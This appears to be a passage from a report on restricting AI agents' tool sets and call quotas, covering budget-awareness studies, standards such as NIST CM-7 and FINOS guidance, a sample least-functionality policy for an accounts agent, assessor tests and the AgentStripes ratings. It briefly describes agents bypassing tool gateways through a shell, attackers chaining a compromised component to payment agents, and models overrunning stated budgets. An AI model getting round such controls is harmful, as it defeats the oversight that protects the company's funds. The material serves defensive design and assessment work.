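Caps can also distort the data used to set later caps. If the company enforces a cap of 12, no successful run in next year's records will have more than 12 calls, and the new 95th percentile will probably be below 12. Chen and colleagues avoid this by treating an interrupted run as evidence only that the task needed at least as much as the run had used. A company could instead collect its data without a cap in a test environment. It should repeat the measurement when it changes the model, because another model may need more calls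 for the same work.

### Rare long tasks and agents that work for hours

A quota with a false-denial rate of 1% can still make the agent fail every task of one kind. Suppose the two runs above 18 calls were both year-end disputes covering a dozen invoices. With a cap of 18, the agent would fail at every such dispute, which may be where its help is most useful. A separate cap for year-end disputes would let the agent finish them without raising the cap to 41 for ordinary questions. If the harness can't identify these disputes in advance, it can pause the run at 18 calls, save the work done so far, and let a clerk approve more calls.

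Many agents now work for hours on software or research, but the caps described here suit much shorter tasks. An agent that makes one tool call every 30 seconds would reach the moderate denial-of-wallet cap of 15 calls in seven and a half minutes and the relaxed cap of 30 in 15 minutes. The 400 tool calls in *Bounded Autonomy* would last more than three hours at that pace, but the run's deadline would stop the agent after 35 minutes. Neither experiment tested tasks that take hours.

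Raising the caps according to what each tool can do is safer than multiplying every cap by 20, which would let these agents finish but would also multiply the bound on losses by 20. An agent that spends five hours investigating differences in the accounts may need thousands of calls to read records, but it doesn't need more payments than an agent that works for ten minutes. The quota on `schedule_payment` and the cap on money can therefore stay the same.

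For the other tools, the harness can renew a quota when the agent reaches a verified milestone, as in the denial-of-wallet defence. An agent stuck in a loop then runs out of calls, while one that makes progress can continue. The number of renewals also needs a limit. Milestones are easiest to verify when the work leaves clear records, such as reconciled accounts or passing software tests. Open-ended research may produce nothing that software can check, so somebody has to decide from time to time whether the agent should continue.

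### Whether models adapt to a stated budget

A model that knows its remaining budget might save its calls for when they are most useful. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sets of questions that a model could answer with or without a web search. For one set of 500 questions, the prompt gave a total budget of $10,000, the price of a search, and the numbers of questions answered and searches made so far. The researchers varied the price so that the budget covered searches for 1% to 100% of the questions. One version of the prompt also stated how many searches remained, while the other left the model to work this out.

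When the prompt stated how much of the budget was left, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still regularly exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest to staying within it, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 3.1 responded only weakly to the price. When the models had to calculate what was left themselves, none controlled how much they searched.

They were also bad at choosing which questions to search for. Some models picked the most useful search when the budget was very small, but their choices got much worse as the budget grew. However, they saw one question at a time, so they couldn't know whether a later one would need the search more. The models Wu and colleagues name in these results are open ones with 3 to 120 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better.

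The researchers did better with a small classifier that reads the model's internal state and estimates whether the model needs help with a question. Software then gave the available searches to the questions with the highest estimates. With searches for 40% of the questions, this raised one Qwen model's accuracy score from 0.74 to 0.78. The method requires access to the model's internal state, which providers of closed models generally don't offer.

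Liu and colleagues had more success with stated budgets. Their software enforced a limit on searches and page visits, and after every tool result it showed the agent how many it had used and how many remained. The prompt explained how to adapt when many or few were left. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that take a lot of searching, this raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 12.6% to 14.6% and that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 12.2% to 14.0%. With 10 calls per tool and the running count, Gemini did as well as it had with 100 calls and no count, and it made 40% fewer searches.

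Differences between the two experiments may explain their results. Liu and colleagues gave the agent a budget for one question, so it had to decide only whether to continue. Wu and colleagues asked it to ration searches across hundreds of unrelated questions and did not enforce the limit while it was choosing. More capable models aren't necessarily better at managing a budget. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five frontier agents to predict at each step how much more they would need to finish, and found only a weak correlation (about 0.35) between an agent's general ability and its awareness of its budget. *AllocBench* (2026) reports that frontier models can divide a budget sensibly in an abstract exercise but fail to do so when deciding whether to build a reusable tool.

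A company should therefore have the gateway enforce the quota, and can also have it show the agent how much of the quota is left. If the accounts agent can see that it has 20 entries left and 31 invoices to enter, it can ask the clerk which invoices are urgent before it starts.

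## Least functionality as a requirement in standards and official guidance

Several standards bodies and security agencies now tell organizations to restrict the tools an agent can use. Few discuss how many times the agent may use them, and those that do mostly ask for a rate limit rather than a quota. Most of the documents are voluntary, and a company has to add a good deal of detail to any of them before an assessor could test the accounts agent against it.

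### How binding the texts are

In the United States, NIST's catalogue is the most binding of these texts, because federal agencies must apply it to most of their information systems. Other organizations can adopt it voluntarily or agree to it in a contract. But CM-7, its control on least functionality, doesn't mention agents and leaves each organization to decide which functions are essential.

NIST is planning more specific guidance in the form of overlays, which are selections of controls from the catalogue adapted to one kind of system. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed use cases, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. NIST began with a concept paper in August 2025. ExecutiveGov reported that the paper's examples included an office assistant that creates calendar entries.

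On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS ("Securing AI Systems") to COSIS, because an executive order had told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The project's page still lists no draft for either of the two agent overlays. Its only outline, which NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January, covers predictive AI. A federal agency that runs an agent today therefore has to work out for itself how CM-7 applies to tools.

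The Secure Controls Framework, a free catalogue of 1,534 controls, already has one for agents, AAT-29.2 (*AI Agent Limitations*). The control binds only organizations that choose to follow the catalogue or promise a customer that they will.

The most official guidance written specifically for agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in 2026 with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is general advice, which the agencies tell readers not to treat as legal advice. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, offers more technical detail in its *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework*, which is also voluntary.

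Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) compare the safeguards listed in *AgentStripes*, a method for rating released agents, with existing standards and one binding law, the European Union's AI Act. Articles 12 to 15 of the Act cover record-keeping, transparency, human oversight with a way to stop the system, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems. In their summary, Naik and colleagues relate these articles to safeguards such as an emergency stop and approval before consequential actions, but not to least privilege or a limit on the length of a run. A company might well restrict an agent's tools to meet the cybersecurity article, but that would be its own choice of method.

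More standards may follow. Naik and colleagues list two IEEE agent projects that have not yet published any text, and a NIST initiative on agent standards that has produced no requirements.

### What the texts ask of the tool set

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners come close to asking for a closed tool set. They recommend restricting agents to an allowlist of approved tools and versions, and regularly verifying that these are secure. Listing versions helps catch changes to an approved tool, such as the extra `pay_now` argument. The agencies also want a central service to check authorization for every request, and they say agents must not be able to change their own privileges.

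One of their scenarios shows why the gateway has to check each call. A company gives a customer-support agent broad access at startup, including access to another firm's scheduling component, which an attacker then takes over. Because the agent keeps relying on stored authorization decisions, the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

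The allowlist recommendation appears under the management of third-party components. This is a weakness because a company could conclude that the recommendation doesn't cover tools it wrote itself. The accounts agent's most dangerous tool, `schedule_payment`, might be one of those. The agencies' general advice to limit privileges to the minimum needed for the task would still apply.

They also say that organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, the accounts agent shouldn't pay invoices at all, however well the company restricts it. In another scenario, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and an attacker who compromises one low-risk tool can use that access to approve payments without setting off an alert.

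The Secure Controls Framework's AAT-29.2 uses the term "least functionality" but gives it a different meaning from CM-7. For agents, it means communicating only with the systems, applications, services and networks that the designated tasks need. If `post_entry` and `schedule_payment` run on the same accounting server, an agent that can contact only that server would satisfy this definition while still having the payment tool. The same control also requires least privilege, meaning minimal permissions, and an assessor could object to `schedule_payment` on that basis.

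The definition does cover network access, which a list of tool names can miss. If the accounts agent had a shell, it could contact any server the network allowed, no matter which other tools were on the list. To follow both CM-7 and AAT-29.2, a company should restrict the tools and the network.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes lists of common security risks, treats surplus tools as part of a risk called "excessive agency". In FINOS's summary of the 2025 entry, a core example is an extension that is meant to run one shell command but doesn't block others. OWASP recommends minimizing both the extensions and their permissions. Its 2026 list for agents adds an entry on unexpected code execution, which recommends a sandbox and a version-controlled allowlist for anything that runs automatically.

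FINOS gives the most precise instructions. It says a company should keep a table of the functions and data each type of agent can use, with a business reason for every permission, and review it periodically. A tool gateway, which FINOS calls a "tool manager", checks the agent's identity, the requested function and its arguments, then refuses and logs anything outside the agent's scope. FINOS warns that a gateway is only advisory if the agent can restart, alter or bypass it.

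An agent with a shell can bypass a gateway, so FINOS adds a second layer in the operating system. This layer allows a command only if the program's exact path is listed and the arguments match the pattern set for it. The argument values matter as well as their pattern, because a command that deletes the folder `./build` has the same form as one that deletes the whole disk.

Programs that run other code, such as Python, shouldn't be on the list. Forbidding a few options isn't enough, because Python can take its code from files, input or settings. FINOS would run such programs in a short-lived sandbox with no credentials and, by default, no network access. The result is a proposal, such as a set of file changes, and applying it takes a separate call that the company can review. This would let a programming agent keep its general-purpose tools while a narrower tool controls what leaves the sandbox.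 FINOS notes that a list of allowed commands restricts what an agent can run but not what it can disclose, so the company also needs controls on outgoing data.

### What the texts ask about the number of calls

The six agencies describe a failure that a quota would help prevent. A small flaw in the coordinating software makes several agents plan the same work repeatedly, and their tool calls increase until the system runs short of resources. The agencies recommend limiting resource use, for instance with rate limits that "interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious workflows". But a rate limit only slows a task down. Interrupting it requires a cap on total calls, time or money, and the agencies don't recommend a cap on calls.

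FINOS also asks for different rate limits for different types of agent. It recommends limits on the value of transactions, which restrict the damage from a payment better than a limit on calls per minute would. It also asks for a timeout and resource limits on each operating system command.

FINOS also recommends limiting how often an agent can be refused in one session. An agent that keeps retrying can learn which calls the policy allows, and detailed refusals would help an attacker learn this faster. The Open Agent Passport instead returns a readable explanation with each refusal, which helps users correct mistakes. A gateway can limit what an attacker learns and still help users if it gives the model a short refusal and shows the full reason only to the clerk and the administrator.

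Some descriptions of least agency limit the number of tool calls as well as the set of tools. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, written for heads of security, summarizes the principle as "grant the narrowest capability that still completes the task", which covers the tool set but doesn't mention the number of calls. Anthropic also published a longer guide, which it announced in *Zero Trust for AI agents* with a call for permissions scoped to each task. According to second-hand accounts, the guide describes the principle more broadly. The notes in jc-aiwiki's *zero trust for ai agents* credit the term to OWASP and define it as restricting what each tool can do, how often and where. The news outlet ForkLog also mentions limits on call frequency, and reports that the guide recommends "deny by default" at the first of its three levels of protection.

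The same guide apparently doesn't treat rate limits as strong protection. According to BestHub's *Anthropic's "Zero Trust for AI Agents" Ebook*, the guide distinguishes controls that make an attack impossible from those that only make it more cumbersome. It puts rate limiting in the second group because attackers are patient and each attempt costs them almost nothing.

That criticism is fair for rate limits but less so for quotas. If the gateway allows 30 entries for a batch and nobody can reset the count, an attacker can't get a thirty-first by waiting, but can still do harm within the 30 permitted calls.

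The table compares the texts.

| Text | Status | Tool set | Number of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-7 in NIST's catalogue | Mandatory for most US federal systems | Essential functions only, as the organization defines them | No cap |
| NIST's agent overlays | Proposed | No draft | No draft |
| Secure Controls Framework, AAT-29.2 | Voluntary | Minimal permissions, systems and networks | No limit |
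| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Advice | Allowlist of tools and versions | Rate limits |
| FINOS | Voluntary | Approved functions and arguments, closed lists of commands | Rate limits, plus limits on transaction value |
| Anthropic's guide, by second-hand accounts | A vendor's advice | Deny by default | Limits on frequency |

### CM-7 written out for the accounts agent

For the accounts agent, the company could fill in the lists that CM-7 leaves blank like this:

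```
control: CM-7, least functionality
system: accounts agent, task enter_invoices
owner: head of accounts
policy maintained by: security administrator

essential tools, each fixed to one version and hash:
  accounting/read_invoice: supplies the invoice text and total
  accounting/lookup_supplier: supplies the supplier number
  accounting/post_entry: writes the ledger entry
all other tools: refuse
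systems the tools may reach: accounting server only

caps for one batch:
  accounting/post_entry: one call per invoice file, at most 30
  all tools together: 120 calls
  model calls: 150

review: every 3 months, and after any change to
        a tool, the model or the task
exceptions: approved by the owner, expire after 7 days
```

The owner decides what the task needs, and the administrator turns that decision into rules. Separating the two jobs makes it harder for one person to add a tool for convenience. The owner also has to give a reason for each tool, as FINOS recommends. Writing the reason down would make it obvious if it were a poor one, such as that the tool came with the accounting system.

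The overall cap of 120 allows three calls for each of 30 invoices, with 30 left for repeated reads and lookups.

Under CM-7(5), the organization sets the review interval. The three-month interval is a judgement, and a company whose tools rarely change could choose a longer one. Reviewing after each change is more important, because an outside firm can alter its server the day after a scheduled review. At each review, the owner should check whether the task still needs every tool, which can't be determined from usage records alone.

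The company needs a separate requirement for payment day, with its own tools and stricter caps, such as three calls to `schedule_payment` of at most €5,000 each.

### Tests for the requirement

An assessor can check most of this requirement in a day or two, using a test copy of the ledger and the accounting server. Of the agent's 40 tools, 37 should be unavailable during the invoice task.

| Subject | What the assessor does | Passing result |
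|---|---|---|
| Unapproved tools | Sends the gateway a valid call to each of the other 37 tools | 37 refusals, all in the log |
| Essential tools | Removes each approved tool in turn and repeats the task | The agent can't complete the task without it |
| Changed tools | Adds `delete_supplier` to the server and `pay_now` to `post_entry` | The gateway refuses the new tool and suspends the changed one |
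| Arguments | Requests a payroll file and an entry of €10,000.01 | Two refusals |
| Other routes | Tries to reach the payment system from the agent's machine without the gateway | No connection and no usable password |
| Quota | With 29 of 30 entries used, sends four more at once, then another through a sub-agent | One more entry, and four refusals |
| Endless runs | Makes `post_entry` fail every time | The run ends at a cap |
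| Outage | Switches off the policy service | The gateway refuses every call |
| Ordinary work | Runs 20 past batches | Every invoice is in the ledger, with no false denials |

For the first test, the assessor should send the calls straight to the gateway rather than ask the agent to make them. If the agent declined, the assessor would not learn whether the gateway would have stopped the call. The calls must also be valid, because the gateway might otherwise refuse them for a missing argument, which would make an open tool look closed.

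The second test checks that the tool set is minimal, and it requires several runs with and without each tool. The last test is necessary because a gateway that refused every call would pass most of the other tests.

Naik and colleagues propose a similar test for endless runs. An assessor sets up situations in which the agent would never stop without a limit, such as a tool that always fails, a goal it can't reach, or a model that keeps calling tools. The assessor runs each situation at least five times, and the configured limit has to end every run.

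Five repetitions are enough for a simple counter, which gives the same result each time. They are rather few when the outcome depends on what the model does. If a fault appears in 10% of runs, the chance of missing it in five independent runs is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

An assessor would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The assessor therefore learns more per test by sending calls directly to the gateway than by conversing with the agent, but only the conversations show whether the whole system works.

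### How strong the evidence is

A company could give an assessor a written policy, the gateway's settings, or a record of the tests, but these don't prove the same thing. A policy may describe a quota that nobody built, and the settings may contain a quota that another setting disables in production.

Naik and colleagues rate each safeguard from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong) and grade the evidence for it separately. The table applies their levels to the quota on `post_entry`. The lowest level, E0, means nobody could assess the safeguard, and it earns no credit.

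| Level | Evidence for the quota | Credit |
|---|---|---:|
| E1 | The company's documentation describes it | 0.50 |
| E2 | The code or settings contain it | 0.70 |
| E3 | The developer's own test runs show it working, and the records pass integrity checks | 0.85 |
| E4 | A published set of tests shows it, and anyone can repeat them | 0.95 |
| E5a | The assessor sees it work in a separate test environment | 1.00 |
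| E5b | A third party independent of both developer and assessor tests it | 1.00 |

The credit for one safeguard is

credit = rating ÷ 3 × evidence credit

A strong quota that exists only in the documentation earns 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, slightly more than an adequate quota in the code, which earns 2/3 × 0.70 ≈ 0.47. Naik and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also report the ratings and the evidence separately. They set minimum requirements that a high score can't replace. The method rates agents from 0 to 7 stripes, and an agent can't get more than two until actual runs have demonstrated its main safety behaviours.

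A limit on runs is one of those behaviours. It can apply to steps, time or spending, so a quota on each tool isn't necessary. The size of the tool set has much less influence on the score. "The set is no larger than the task needs" is part of a safeguard with the lowest weight. Least privilege has a high weight but counts only when it raises the score, so an agent with far too many permissions doesn't score lower for them. Naik and colleagues plan to correct this in the next version.

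A developer could also meet the wording of the method with a useless safeguard, such as a very high limit on steps or an approval function that approves everything by default. For the accounts agent, an assessor has to check both that the cap of 30 works and that it is reasonable for the batch, because a cap of 30,000 would pass the same technical test.

### Findings from 30 public agents

Naik and colleagues applied the method to 30 popular agent projects on GitHub. They didn't run any of the agents for these ratings. Language models, nearly all of them Claude Sonnet 5.5, read selected code and documentation, and ordinary software checked that the models' quotations appeared in the files. Three models judged each project.

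The judges could rate least privilege in 28 projects and found it adequate or better in 14. They could rate policy enforcement by software, rather than by prompt instructions, in 29 projects and found it adequate or better in 18. These results are more encouraging than those of Madatha's survey of configuration files, but a project can restrict permissions in its code without declaring the restrictions there.

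Seven of the projects were frameworks for building agents, and six of these failed the safety requirements as shipped. Three of the six failed only because a safeguard they offered was off by default: human approval in LangGraph, a step limit in Agno and sandboxed execution in OpenAI's kit for building agents. A company can switch such a safeguard on, so these results are weak evidence of what the frameworks can do. But they show that an assessor should examine the settings of the company's own agent and not rely on the framework's list of features.

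The overall levels are less reliable than the individual findings about defaults. Without test runs, no project could get more than two stripes. One got two, 17 got one, and the other 12 got no definite level because the judges hadn't seen the necessary files. For four projects, the judges didn't see enough to rate the limit on runs. The levels matched for 27 of 30 projects when a second panel read the same files, but for only 11 of 22 when the selection of files changed.

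All the judges came from one model family, nobody compared their ratings with those of human experts, and the researchers revised their rules after seeing the first results. The researchers advise against using the levels as evidence of compliance or as grounds for accepting an agent into service. An assessor of the accounts agent can still use their grades of evidence and test for endless runs, since neither depends on the judges' ratings.
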